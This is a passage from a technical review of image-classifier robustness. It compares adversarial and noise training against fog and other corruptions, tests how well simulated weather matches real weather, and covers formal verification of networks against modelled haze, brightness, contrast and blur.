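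Training on random noise can also do less harm than training on adversarial perturbations, depending on how researchers use the noise. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50, adding strong Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) to half of the images. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2 to 49.4 percent, while accuracy on fog fell only from 46 to 44 percent and accuracy on contrast stayed at 39 percent. When Yin and colleagues added noise of varying strength to every training image, accuracy fell by 10 points on fog and 9 points on contrast.

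Clean images in the mixture probably explain part of this difference. In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained with noise on every image reached 71.5 percent accuracy in fog, while one trained with noise on half the images reached 78.7 percent (with a different noise strength). The first network had also adapted to the noise strength used in training, with its lowest error near that strength and higher error when there was less noise. Kireev and colleagues found no such effect after adversarial training, which allows any perturbation up to the limit.

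Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network that learns which patterns confuse the classifier most. Accuracy in snow rose from 33 to 36 percent when this noise was independent from pixel to pixel, and to 39 percent when it could form patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which look a little like snowflakes. Neither version helped in fog. The best method in fog combined Gaussian noise with photographs repainted in the styles of artworks and reached 57 percent, compared with 46 percent for ordinary training.

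Training on varied changes to whole images seems to protect better against fog than training on changes to separate pixels. AutoAugment trains a network on a learned mixture of image transformations, tuned only for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because the benchmark tests for those. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy still rose from 90.0 to 94.6 percent in fog and from 82.3 to 95.3 percent under altered contrast. On ImageNet, it rose from 57.2 to 65.3 percent in fog.

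Adversarial training with Robey's weather model G(x, δ) searches for the worst case over a few settings instead of thousands of separate pixels. The protection depends on how well G matches the weather the camera operates in.

How far such training extends to other conditions is uncertain. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur didn't protect against others. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the available corruptions except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy under altered contrast rose from 82.3 to 90.2 percent, but accuracy in fog rose only from 90.0 to 90.6 percent.

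### Larger and newer networks

The breakdowns by corruption type above are dated in one respect. They describe networks from 2019 to 2021 that were trained on at most about 1.2 million images, while many current vision systems start from models trained on hundreds or thousands of times as many.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 pretrained models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed test images in six ways, using ImageNet-C corruptions, random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, inserted objects and changes of artistic style. No per-pixel bound limited these changes. For each model, they counted the images it classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it.

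The failure rate fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by about 13 for every tenfold increase in model size. Part of the apparent effect of data comes from model size, because the larger models also tended to have more data. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3 percent of images despite having far less training data than some of the other models. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute its strength partly to careful selection of the data. General robustness can therefore improve greatly without any training within a per-pixel bound. But this overall rate mixes fog with masks and paintings, and the older experiments show that an average can easily improve while accuracy in fog gets worse.

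*A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bounded adversarial training method that learns a reference point for each class from clean images only, and trains the rest of the network on both clean and adversarial images. The paper reports higher accuracy than other adversarial training methods on clean images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images. It also reports accuracy on common corruptions that is competitive with those methods, but the networks they produce may all share the weakness in fog.

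Zimmerli and colleagues also tested how far training on one kind of change carries over to similar ones. They continued training three ResNet-50 networks with coloured geometric masks laid over half of the images. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes, but not to masks in new colours. Training on a perturbation can therefore protect against only some of its variations, even when they all look alike to a person.

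## Do the simulated corruptions used as evidence match real ones?

Nearly all the experiments on adversarial training and corruptions used software to alter clean photographs. The common-corruptions benchmark simulates fog with random cloud textures, and a network that does badly on these may not do badly on a foggy road. This uncertainty affects both sides of the dispute, because defenders of the pixel bound rely on simulated noise and critics rely on simulated fog.

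### Segmentation models in real weather

The most direct comparison of simulated and real conditions concerns semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries. It tested each network on Cityscapes images altered with the benchmark's 15 corruptions, all at severity 3 out of 5, and on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night. The paper doesn't state how many networks it tested, but it lists 26 designs trained on Cityscapes.

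The score was the mean intersection over union. For each class, this metric divides the area where the prediction and the correct labels overlap by the total area they cover. The mean is taken over all classes. Agnihotri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the networks' scores on simulated images and their scores on real ones. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

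| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The ranges in the last column come from the standard formula, which assumes that the 26 networks are independent. Many share components, so the true uncertainty is larger. The ranges for fog and night include zero even without this added uncertainty. The simulated scores account for 75 percent of the variation in real scores for snow and 12 percent for fog, calculated by squaring the correlations.

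*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, lists among its contributions the finding that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real changes in conditions. Agnihotri and colleagues also write that researchers no longer need to collect such images outdoors. But they warn in the same paper that the simulated versions of fog and brightness fail to capture the real conditions.

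The results support the warning. The favourable reading holds for the average and for snow, but the argument about pixel bounds concerns particular corruptions, and the simulation matters most for fog. A high correlation between averages may also mean only that good networks do well on everything. Simulated frost followed real fog more closely than simulated fog did, although the ranges overlap. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the networks respond to frost and fog in similar ways. The frost corruption overlays a partly transparent picture of frost on the image, which fades the scene as fog does.

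The benchmark's fog doesn't use the scattering formula, so the weak result for fog is not evidence against the formula. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to test corruptions that account for distance. The result for night is unsurprising, because the brightness corruption makes images brighter, while a night scene is dark and contains strong lamps.

### Ranking networks and predicting their errors

Suppose three networks make errors on 10, 20 and 30 percent of images in simulated fog, and on 40, 50 and 60 percent in real fog. The correlation is 1 and the simulated ranking is correct, but the simulation underestimates each network's error rate by 30 percentage points. If the real error rates were instead 30, 20 and 10 percent, the simulation would give the correct average but reverse the ranking.

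Even the correlation of 0.867 for snow only helps a developer rank networks and choose between them. It doesn't give the size of the error, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether a car may drive in fog.

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate than ordinary ones in simulated fog. The ACDC study doesn't directly test whether this is also true in real fog, because its networks differ in design rather than in whether they had adversarial training. But real fog reduces contrast, and adversarially trained networks also lost accuracy when software reduced the contrast without adding a cloud texture. They would therefore probably do worse than ordinary networks in real fog too, though the loss could be much larger or smaller than the 40 points that one of them lost on ImageNet.

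In SemSegBench, attacks within a per-pixel bound of 8/255 made almost every segmentation model fail completely, so the results couldn't be used to rank the models by robustness. When the attacks were limited by Euclidean distance instead, robustness correlated positively but not strongly with a model's worst score on the simulated corruptions.

### Training on simulated fog and testing in real fog

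If simulated fog resembles real fog closely enough, training on it should help a network in real fog. Mohamed and Huang tested this with about 270,000 clear daytime photographs from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of driving scenes. Their simulator, Clear2Fog, estimates the distance to every pixel and applies the scattering formula. They trained the object detector Faster R-CNN separately on the clear photographs, on foggy copies with a visibility of 150 metres, and on foggy copies with five visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. They repeated each training run three times.

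In simulated fog, the detectors trained on clear images did noticeably worse than those trained on fog. Mohamed and Huang then tested the detectors on 1,140 photographs of real fog from the Seeing Through Fog collection. They scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds objects and locates them accurately.

| Training images | Score in real fog |
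|---|---|
| Clear | 0.0653 ± 0.0006 |
| Simulated fog, 150 m | 0.0630 ± 0.0010 |
| Simulated fog, 50 to 300 m | 0.0590 ± 0.0010 |

In real fog, the detector never trained on fog scored highest. The differences are small, but larger than the variation between training runs. Training on fog from an older simulator, Multifog KITTI, did not help either. The detector trained that way scored 0.0597, compared with 0.0603 for one trained on the corresponding clear images.

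All of these scores are very low, and fog may not be the main reason. The real photographs come from a different region and camera, and without a test on clear photographs from that camera, the effect of fog can't be separated from the effects of those differences. A detector trained on part of the real fog collection scored 0.2553 on the held-out part, so a small amount of suitable real data helped far more than hundreds of thousands of simulated images.

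Mohamed and Huang also tried training on simulated fog before training on real fog. At the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, this lowered the score from the comparison figure of 0.2553 to between 0.2357 and 0.2487. At ten times that rate, all the scores were above 0.2553. The headline improvement of 0.0117 came from the older simulator, while Clear2Fog's best improvement was 0.0057. These gains are uncertain because the comparison figure came from the usual rate, and Mohamed and Huang compared the different rates on the test images.

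A simulation that looks more realistic to people isn't necessarily more useful for training. When Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of simulated images of 20 scenes, the participants chose Clear2Fog as more realistic than Multifog KITTI 93 percent of the time. But when both simulators estimated distance the same way, the difference in detection scores was too small to distinguish from chance. The ACDC study also supports this, because simulated snow had the highest correlation even though it looks different from real snow to a person.

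### Driving models with simulated and real disturbances

*Lost in Fog* tests only simulated corruptions, with no photographs of real bad weather for comparison. It uses Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and explains its decision in words. The experimenters altered the camera images from 1,996 recorded drives in eight ways. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the one the car actually took, along with how often the model's explanation and path changed.

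| Condition | Average error | Explanation changed | Path changed by more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 grey levels | 2.01 m | 18% | 19% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 35% | 49% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 45% | 61% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 53% | 71% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39% | 52% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 32% | 35% |
| Fog, visibility about 500 m | 2.06 m | 17% | 18% |
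| Fog, visibility about 100 m | 2.09 m | 34% | 47% |

The changes in the last column are less alarming than the paper suggests. It describes a change of 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but its formula takes the square root of the summed squared differences at all 64 points of the path. A total of 5 metres therefore corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.6 metres at each point. If the path drifts away steadily, it ends about 1.1 metres from the original.

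Large pixel changes had surprisingly little effect on the average error. Noise with σ = 10 puts more than 40 percent of the values outside the 8/255 bound, but the average error hardly changed. Fog with a visibility of 100 metres can change a dark object 50 metres away by well over 100 grey levels, yet it increased the average error less than the two strongest noise settings did. In this simulation, how far an image fell outside the bound was a poor predictor of harm. The model's plans had no effect on the next camera images, so errors couldn't build up as they might on a real drive.

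*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested a real car, which allowed errors to build up. A small network steered a Volkswagen Passat using camera images, at 20 kilometres per hour along a public street with parked cars. In the first set of tests, software added simulated disturbances to the live images before the network received them.

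The network's errors on recorded images only partly predicted failure rates on the street. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56 across combinations of disturbance and severity. None of the five combinations with the largest errors on recorded images was among the five with the highest failure rates. One filter barely changed the steering on recorded images but still caused a collision near the end of the route. Even a perfect simulation of a camera image is therefore not enough to predict how the whole car will behave.

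These driving tests left out fog and simulated shot noise because the software was too slow. Fog took 288 milliseconds per image, and the car's camera needed a result within 33. The car completed its route with Gaussian noise at the highest severity, but the severity levels have no physical scale. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) set the levels in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* by strengthening each effect until they could no longer understand the scene, then dividing the range below that point into five steps.

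The second set of vehicle tests used real disturbances: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops and sun glare. The original network completed only one of its 12 runs. A copy trained further on a mixture of ordinary and software-altered images completed all 12. This is the best evidence here that training on simulated changes, even crude ones, can help in real conditions. It is still limited, because the training and the tests took place on the same street. The researchers also didn't test a copy that had the same amount of further training without the altered images, so some of the improvement could come from the additional training itself.

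The two sets of tests also allow a rough comparison of individual effects. Simulated sun glare caused failures at the three highest severities, and real sun glare caused a collision in every run. But the original network completed its route with simulated raindrops at the highest severity, while with real raindrops it failed in all three runs, after 35 to 61 percent of the route. The simulated raindrops may have been too mild, although the runs with real raindrops used a longer route.

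### Photographs of the same scene with and without fog

Subtracting a clear photograph of a scene from a foggy one would test the pixel bound without simulation, because the difference shows how much each pixel's value changed. The smartphone dataset described earlier already provides matching clean and noisy pairs for sensor noise. For outdoor fog, however, Xie and colleagues consider it almost impossible to obtain a clear photograph that matches the foggy one pixel for pixel, with the same objects and light.

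Kang, Garg and Bharadwaj (2026), in *Input-Adaptive Gating of a Dehazing Front-End*, built a system to help firefighters see the outlines of a smoke-filled room. They first trained its smoke-removal network on 1,399 images with simulated haze, but an experienced firefighter who reviewed the early results said the haze didn't look like conditions in a fire. They then retrained the network on 165 real image pairs, 110 with smoke from machines rather than fires and 55 with dense haze. They don't report how the first version performed on real smoke, so the benefit of retraining is unknown.

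Over their 12 test pairs, which used real smoke from a machine, the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the smoky image and the clear one averaged 13.60 decibels. This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 53 grey levels. A pair that stayed within 8/255 would have a ratio of at least 30 decibels, so a typical pair in this set is far outside that limit, as the scattering formula predicts for dense smoke. Twelve such pairs can't show how much a thin natural fog changes a street scene.

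Other collections come closer to natural fog or allow better control, but none offers both:

- *End-to-End Single Image Fog Removal using Enhanced Cycle Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes 200 outdoor scenes from fixed webcams, each with one clear image and four images in natural fog of different densities. The images of a scene can be up to a year apart, so the light, the plants and the parked cars may differ too.
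- Ding and colleagues drove through real fog and photographed the same routes again in clear, overcast weather. Overcast light is a good match for fog, but a moving car can't return to exactly the same camera positions.
- *A New Real-World Video Dataset for the Comparison of Defogging Algorithms* (2023) describes a chamber filled with machine-made fog. A camera recorded the same objects with and without fog, under several kinds of lighting, and also measured their distance. The chamber is much smaller than a street.
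- *STEREOFOG* (2023) contains 10,067 pairs of clear and foggy images from a university campus in Salt Lake City. It grades the fog by how blurred the image is, which gives neither the visibility nor the size of the pixel changes.

*Clear Roads, Clear Vision* (2025), a survey of methods for removing weather effects from images, lists more real pairs, including 33 in the Dense-Haze dataset and 55 in NH-HAZE. For at least one of the survey's collections, the photographers made the haze with two fog machines and a fan.

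Published measurements of per-pixel changes in natural fog are hard to find and may not exist. The webcam images could provide a first estimate. Comparing two clear images from different days would show how much the pixels change without fog, and comparing a clear image with a foggy one would show how much more they change with it. A single moving branch could determine the largest difference, so the measurement should also report how many pixels change by more than 8 grey levels.

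Researchers could use the fog chamber to test the scattering formula. Because the distances are known, they could find the fog density and airlight that best reproduce each foggy image, then measure the largest pixel difference that remains. If that difference were only a few grey levels, the formula with a small margin for error would describe that fog well, even though the fog changes many pixels by much more than 8/255.

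## What does verification show when the corruption itself is modelled?

A verifier can check sets other than the ball if they can be described in equations it can handle. For several corruptions those equations are short, and the set can contain just the images that the corruption produces at all strengths up to a limit. Networks tolerate much larger pixel changes of this kind than the ball allows, but a proof about a model of haze covers real haze only if the model is accurate.

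### Haze as a single variable

Paterson and colleagues model uniform haze by mixing every pixel x with one haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − h)x + hC

The haze level h runs from 0, the clear image, to 1, a uniform patch of colour C. The model is the fog formula with h = 1 − t and C as the airlight, assuming everything in the picture is equally far away. This assumption is reasonable for a picture that contains little besides a traffic sign.

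The verifier receives four conditions: the haze level h lies between 0 and some limit p, each pixel equals its formula in h, the network computes its scores from those pixels, and some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If no value of h meets all four, the network's answer is correct at every haze level up to p. Otherwise, the verifier returns a hazy image that the network gets wrong. Because x and C are fixed numbers, every pixel is a linear function of h, which suits Marabou, the complete verifier that Paterson and colleagues used.

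They applied this to two small networks, 1A and 1B, which classify 81.6 and 84.7 percent of German speed-limit signs correctly. For 30 images of the same speed limit, they searched for the smallest ball and the lowest haze level at which each network fails. The paper prints six of the results:

| Image | Ball, 1A | Ball, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
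| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

Converting both measures to grey levels makes them comparable. The ball results correspond to changes of about 0.5 to 2.5 levels. With a haze colour of 0.8, the lowest haze level in the table changes a pixel with value 0.1 by 40 levels, and the highest changes it by 148. For a sign 50 metres away, those haze levels correspond to visibilities of about 590 and 85 metres. A developer who looked only at the ball results would conclude that these networks can't withstand any weather.

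Ranking the networks by the size of the ball they withstand can also give the wrong order for haze. On image 4, network 1B withstands the larger ball, but 1A withstands more haze. The table shows the same reversal for image 52, although the paper's text describes that image the other way round.

The four ties in the ball columns come from the search, which repeatedly halves an interval. Every printed value is an odd multiple of 1/512, which suggests it is the midpoint of a final interval about one grey level wide. Two networks tie whenever their limits fall in the same interval. On image 4 the ball limits fall in neighbouring intervals, so they may be almost equal, whereas the haze limits are 25 intervals apart. The six selected rows are enough to refute the assumption that the network with the larger certified ball always copes better with haze, but they can't show how often reversals happen.

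For all 30 signs, testing hazy copies gave the same limit as the proof. There was an exception on CIFAR-10, where one network misclassified an image at h = 0.0723, classified it correctly at 0.18, and misclassified it again at 0.365. Testing found only the last failure, because the halving search got a correct answer at 0.25 and then tested only higher values. The first range of failures covered at least 0.0723 to 0.15, so tests at intervals of 0.05 would have found it. A set with one variable is small enough to test at closely spaced points, and the proof then rules out failures between them.

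A perfect score in haze can also be meaningless. At h = 1 every image is the same uniform patch, which both of the larger convolutional networks in the study label as one particular speed limit. Signs with that limit therefore appear almost unaffected by haze, even when no sign is visible.

### Noise, brightness and contrast on a runway

Paterson and colleagues verified only haze and used testing for contrast and blur. Their contrast formula isn't linear in ε because it divides by 1 − ε. Writing k for 1/(1 − ε) turns the formula into 0.5 + k(x − 0.5), which is linear in k, apart from the cut-off at 0 and 1.

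Elboher and colleagues use a contrast formula of this form for a prototype Airbus network. It sorts greyscale pictures taken from taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing, and it has about 8,000 neurons and an input of 32 × 32 pixels. The study covers the 1,145 test images that the network classified correctly, and compares three kinds of change:

- Noise is the ball, so each pixel may move independently by up to ε.
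- Brightness adds the same number b to every pixel, with b between −β and β.
- Contrast multiplies each pixel's distance from 0.2585, the mean pixel value, by a factor c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

An extra layer in front of the network models a brightness change with one new input, b, which feeds into every pixel with weight 1. Contrast also needs only one input. The verifier then handles the extended network like any other.

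The table shows how many images were proved robust. The noise and brightness columns count 1,097 images, because the analysis of the other 48 ran out of time.

| Size of change | Noise | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 235 (21%) | not tested | not tested |
| 0.1 | 14 (1%) | 1,073 (98%) | 1,103 (96%) |
| 0.2 | 2 (0.2%) | 1,044 (95%) | 1,065 (93%) |
| 0.5 | not tested | 958 (87%) | 839 (73%) |

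Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. But at equal sizes, no network could have given the opposite result. Adding b to every pixel moves each one by |b|, so every brightness change up to β lies inside the noise ball of radius β, and any brightness counterexample is also a noise counterexample.

The same applies to contrast. A pixel between 0 and 1 is at most 0.7415 away from 0.2585, so a contrast change of size γ moves it by at most 0.7415γ. The contrast set for γ = 0.2 therefore fits inside a ball of radius 0.15, and the verifier could prove only 4 images at that radius.

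Set inclusion determines which failure count must be at least as large, but not by how much, and it doesn't apply when the brightness change is larger than the ball. The verifier found counterexamples for 139 images at a brightness limit of 0.5 and for 325 images in a ball of 0.05. This network therefore fails more often against the worst pattern of changes than against uniform shifts up to ten times as large.

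At ε = 0.1 the verifier found actual counterexamples for 829 images and left 254 undecided, so a weak verifier can explain only part of the low figures for noise. But random noise would almost never produce those counterexamples.

Brightness and contrast vary unpredictably outdoors, so Elboher and colleagues find it reassuring that the network is more robust to changes in them than to noise. The 98 percent proved for brightness is reassuring, but the comparison with noise is not. Even the brightness result is reassuring only for changes that add the same amount to every pixel, as a constant veil of glare does, and a longer exposure multiplies the pixel values instead.

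The one-variable sets were also much faster to check. At size 0.1, successful proofs took an average of 19 seconds for contrast, 80 seconds for brightness and 31 minutes for noise. The researchers settled about 60 percent of the queries without running the verifier, because a proof for a large change also covers every smaller one, and a counterexample for a small change is also a counterexample for every larger one.

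### Blur along a straight line

Blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of that pixel and its neighbours. Brückner and Lomuscio make the weights vary gradually with a blur strength z, from no blur at z = 0 to full blur at z = 1. For diagonal motion blur over three pixels, the centre has weight 1 − 2z/3 and its two diagonal neighbours have weight z/3 each, so all three count equally at full blur.

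The result is again linear in one variable, because

x′ = (1 − z)x + z · (fully blurred x)

This is the haze formula with the blurred image in place of the uniform haze colour. Haze, brightness, contrast and this kind of blur each move the image along a straight line, each in a different direction.

Having a single variable also makes the proof fast. When a verifier's bounds on the network's scores are too loose, it can split the range of z into short pieces and check each one separately. A ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables, so even halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

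Brückner and Lomuscio tested a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the number of images for which they proved the network robust at every corruption strength up to full.

| Width in pixels | Box blur | Motion blur at 0° | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 42 | 46 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 43 |
| 7 | 14 | 24 | 40 |
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 40 |

The verifier found a counterexample for each remaining image, so none were left undecided. If the published times are totals in seconds, each proof or counterexample took between one and five minutes for ResNet18 and about two seconds for small MNIST networks. With Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's box of pixel intervals, the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any image, even at a width of three pixels.

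The narrower set can also reveal weaknesses that a ball would not. The MNIST networks were provably robust to full nine-pixel motion blur on 36 of 45 images at 90°, but on only 13 at 135°.

This model does not fully match a shaking camera. The image halfway along the line is a mixture of the sharp picture and the fully blurred one, as in a double exposure. A real shake of half the length gives equal weight to about half as many pixels, which produces a different image. The proof covers the full blur of each width tested, but not every shorter blur in between.

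### Guarantees from random copies

Exact verification is hard to apply to the largest networks. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, avoid this problem by changing the classifier. Their smoothed classifier applies a random amount of the corruption to each of many copies of an image and returns the network's most common answer.

Suppose each copy gets a random brightness shift with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the network is right on a share p of the copies. If the incoming image is itself brighter by b, then the whole spread of shifts moves by b. The old and new spreads overlap, so the share of correct answers can fall only so far. The majority answer stays correct as long as

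|b| < 0.4 · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the same inverse Gaussian function as in the formula for noise errors. To guarantee every shift up to 0.4, the network has to be right on more than 84 percent of the copies. Nobody can compute p exactly, so Li and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 copies, and each guarantee has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong.

Their classifiers were correct with a guarantee on 70.0 percent of 500 ImageNet photographs for brightness shifts up to 0.4, or 102 grey levels. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 74.4 percent on the unaltered images to 18.4 percent when an attack chose the shift. Guaranteed accuracy was 61.4 percent for the same brightness shifts combined with multiplying all pixels by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4, and 51.6 percent for strong Gaussian blur. Certifying one photograph took about 200 to 2,000 seconds, and even in ordinary use the system has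 to classify many copies of every image.

Under the power law used earlier, factors from 0.6 to 1.4 correspond to exposures from 1.6 stops under to 1.1 stops over. This range is much wider than the 10 percent in the original weather argument, but it covers only changes that affect all pixels alike. The guarantee also leaves out saturation, because Li and colleagues don't cap values at 1. At a factor of 1.4, a pixel at 0.8 becomes 1.12, which a camera would store as 1.

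Smoothing is simplest when applying a corruption twice has the same effect as applying it once with the strengths added. Gaussian blur has this property if its strength is measured by squared radius. Fog has it too, because when light passes through two layers, their transmissions multiply and their densities add, even when the objects are at different distances. So smoothing could, in principle, certify a classifier directly against fog density. But the main results of Li and colleagues include no fog certificate, and to add random fog, the classifier would need the distance at every pixel of every incoming photograph.

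The benefit also extended, on average, to other corruptions. At the highest severity of the common-corruptions benchmark, a classifier smoothed with blur, brightness, contrast and translation classified 67.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 53.9 percent for an ordinary network. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 18.3 to 21.9 percent, and AugMix, a training method that provides no guarantee, reached 25.7 percent. These averages cover about 20 corruptions, so accuracy on fog could still have fallen.

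### Sets learned from examples

For snow, Robey expected that a second network would have to learn the corruption from data. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, including Robey, turned this idea into a verification method in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). They train a generator on pairs of clean and altered images. It takes a clean image and a short list of numbers, z, and produces an altered version. The perturbation set contains every version it can produce with z within a distance δ of its typical value.

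The verifier then treats the generator and the classifier as one network with z as its input. The generator's last layer uses an S-shaped function, but many verifiers can only handle functions made of straight pieces. The method therefore first encloses this curve between two straight lines. If the verifier reports a counterexample that doesn't lie on the real curve, the method adds tighter lines near that point and runs the verifier again.

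The table gives the number of images proved robust out of 100 CIFAR-10 images for each corruption, along with the average time in seconds.

| Corruption | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 84 (34 s) | 64 (69 s) | 11 (256 s) |
| Contrast | 97 (3 s) | 95 (5 s) | 77 (40 s) |
| Brightness | 97 (3 s) | 96 (5 s) | 86 (19 s) |
| Gaussian blur | 100 (3 s) | 99 (3 s) | 94 (11 s) |

Fog is the hardest of the four, but δ has no physical meaning. It counts standard deviations of the generator's variation, which differ between images and between generators, so δ = 0.2 can't be converted into a visibility. If z were a single number, δ = 0.5 would include about 38 percent of the generator's typical variation, and with more numbers in z it would include less. Software produced the altered images for training, although the paper's title includes the words "real-world".

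Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is limited by the quality of the generator. Under the theory they rely on, most real altered images have some z for which the generator produces a close picture. A proof about the generator's pictures doesn't cover the remaining difference.

Their comparison of training methods gives some support for the ball's predictive value. On altered MNIST digits, they could prove 62.4 percent robust at δ = 0.1 after ordinary training, 73.8 percent after adversarial training, and 86.6 percent after training on the generator's own pictures. But altered digits look little like foggy streets, and the experiments with simulated fog on photographs gave the opposite result.

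Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use learned sets differently. Their system, SEVIN, compresses front-camera images from a driving simulator into a few numbers and divides the space of those numbers into regions by steering action. The verifier then checks, for example, that every image drawn from the "left turn" region makes the controller steer left. Unlike a local certificate, which covers images close to one photograph, such a proof covers a whole kind of situation.

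Parameshwaran and Wang include disturbances by adding images with changed brightness, rotation, translation and motion blur, but not fog, and retraining the compression network. The proof also concerns the images the network reconstructs from its compressed numbers, so a photograph it reconstructs imperfectly may fall outside the verified set.

### A corruption curve with a small ball around it

None of these models reproduces a real corrupted image exactly. One remedy is to follow the corruption model and then allow each pixel a small further change r, limited to η:

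x′ = (1 − h)x + hC + r, with |rᵢ| ≤ η for every pixel i

The first part describes the weather, and the small ball covers the residual r. For a fixed image the formula is linear in both h and r, so existing verifiers can handle it. Elboher and colleagues saw no immediate way to combine contrast with noise, because they applied the noise first and the contrast factor then multiplied it. Adding r after the contrast change avoids that product.

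The toy classifier illustrates the benefit of this. Its first pixel is again 50 metres away and the other two are 100 metres away. A residual can lower the score s = x₃ − x₂ − x₁ by at most 3η, so the largest η that still allows a proof is a third of the lowest s in the fog. The table compares this with using a single ball around the clear image, which must contain both the fog and the residual.

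| Visibility, at least | Lowest s in the fog | Residual allowed around the curve | Residual allowed in a single ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 m | 0.153 | 13 levels | 10 levels |
| 2,000 m | 0.108 | 9 levels | 4 levels |
| 1,000 m | 0.025 | 2 levels | no proof possible |

The runway study makes the same comparison on a real network. Elboher and colleagues proved 194 of the 1,097 images robust to brightness shifts of up to 0.1 combined with a ball of radius 0.05. A single ball needs a radius of 0.15 to contain all of those changes, and they proved only 4 images robust within it.

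With brightness alone, the verifier proved 1,073 images. Adding a residual margin of 13 grey levels removed more than four fifths of those proofs. Even this small margin allows every worst-case pattern of its size, and networks are weak against such patterns. The margin should therefore include only errors that really have a maximum.

Rounding is the one step in forming an image that an absolute bound describes exactly. A camera that stores whole grey levels changes each value by at most half a level, so a ball with η = 0.002 contains every possible rounding error. Even errors this small may make a weak network fail. On image 114 in the traffic-sign study, both networks failed in a ball of less than about one level. Random sensor noise has no maximum, so testing noisy copies at each of several haze levels would give a more useful answer, although not a proof.

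Small balls can also cover the curve. For rotation, Li and colleagues certify a Euclidean ball around each of many rotated copies and prove that every rotation in between falls inside at least one ball. Ordinary certificates for 8/255 could cover haze in the same way. With a haze colour of 0.8, no pixel moves by more than 204 levels between clear air and complete haze, and each ball spans 16 levels. Thirteen balls along the line therefore contain every amount of uniform haze. Reserving 4 of the 8 levels for the residual raises the number of balls to 26.

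The network would still need a certificate at each of those points. Certification becomes harder as haze thickens, because the contrast of more edges falls below 16 levels, which is low enough for a change within 8/255 to erase them. But a certificate for a hazy copy of an image is more relevant to haze than one for the clear original, and it needs no new software.

These results depend on the camera's encoding curve. Suppose the toy scene has a visibility of 1,000 metres, but the fog mixes with the light before the camera encodes it, as with a real camera. With the usual power law, the camera records (0.336, 0.596, 0.8), s is −0.13, and the network no longer outputs "lamp". The earlier proof that it outputs "lamp" for every visibility above 1,000 metres is still mathematically correct, but it applies to images that this camera doesn't produce.

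Choosing a different visibility doesn't make the proof apply. The closest image on the simple curve has a visibility of about 470 metres, and one of its pixels is wrong by 12 grey levels, while the proof at 1,000 metres allowed a residual of 2.

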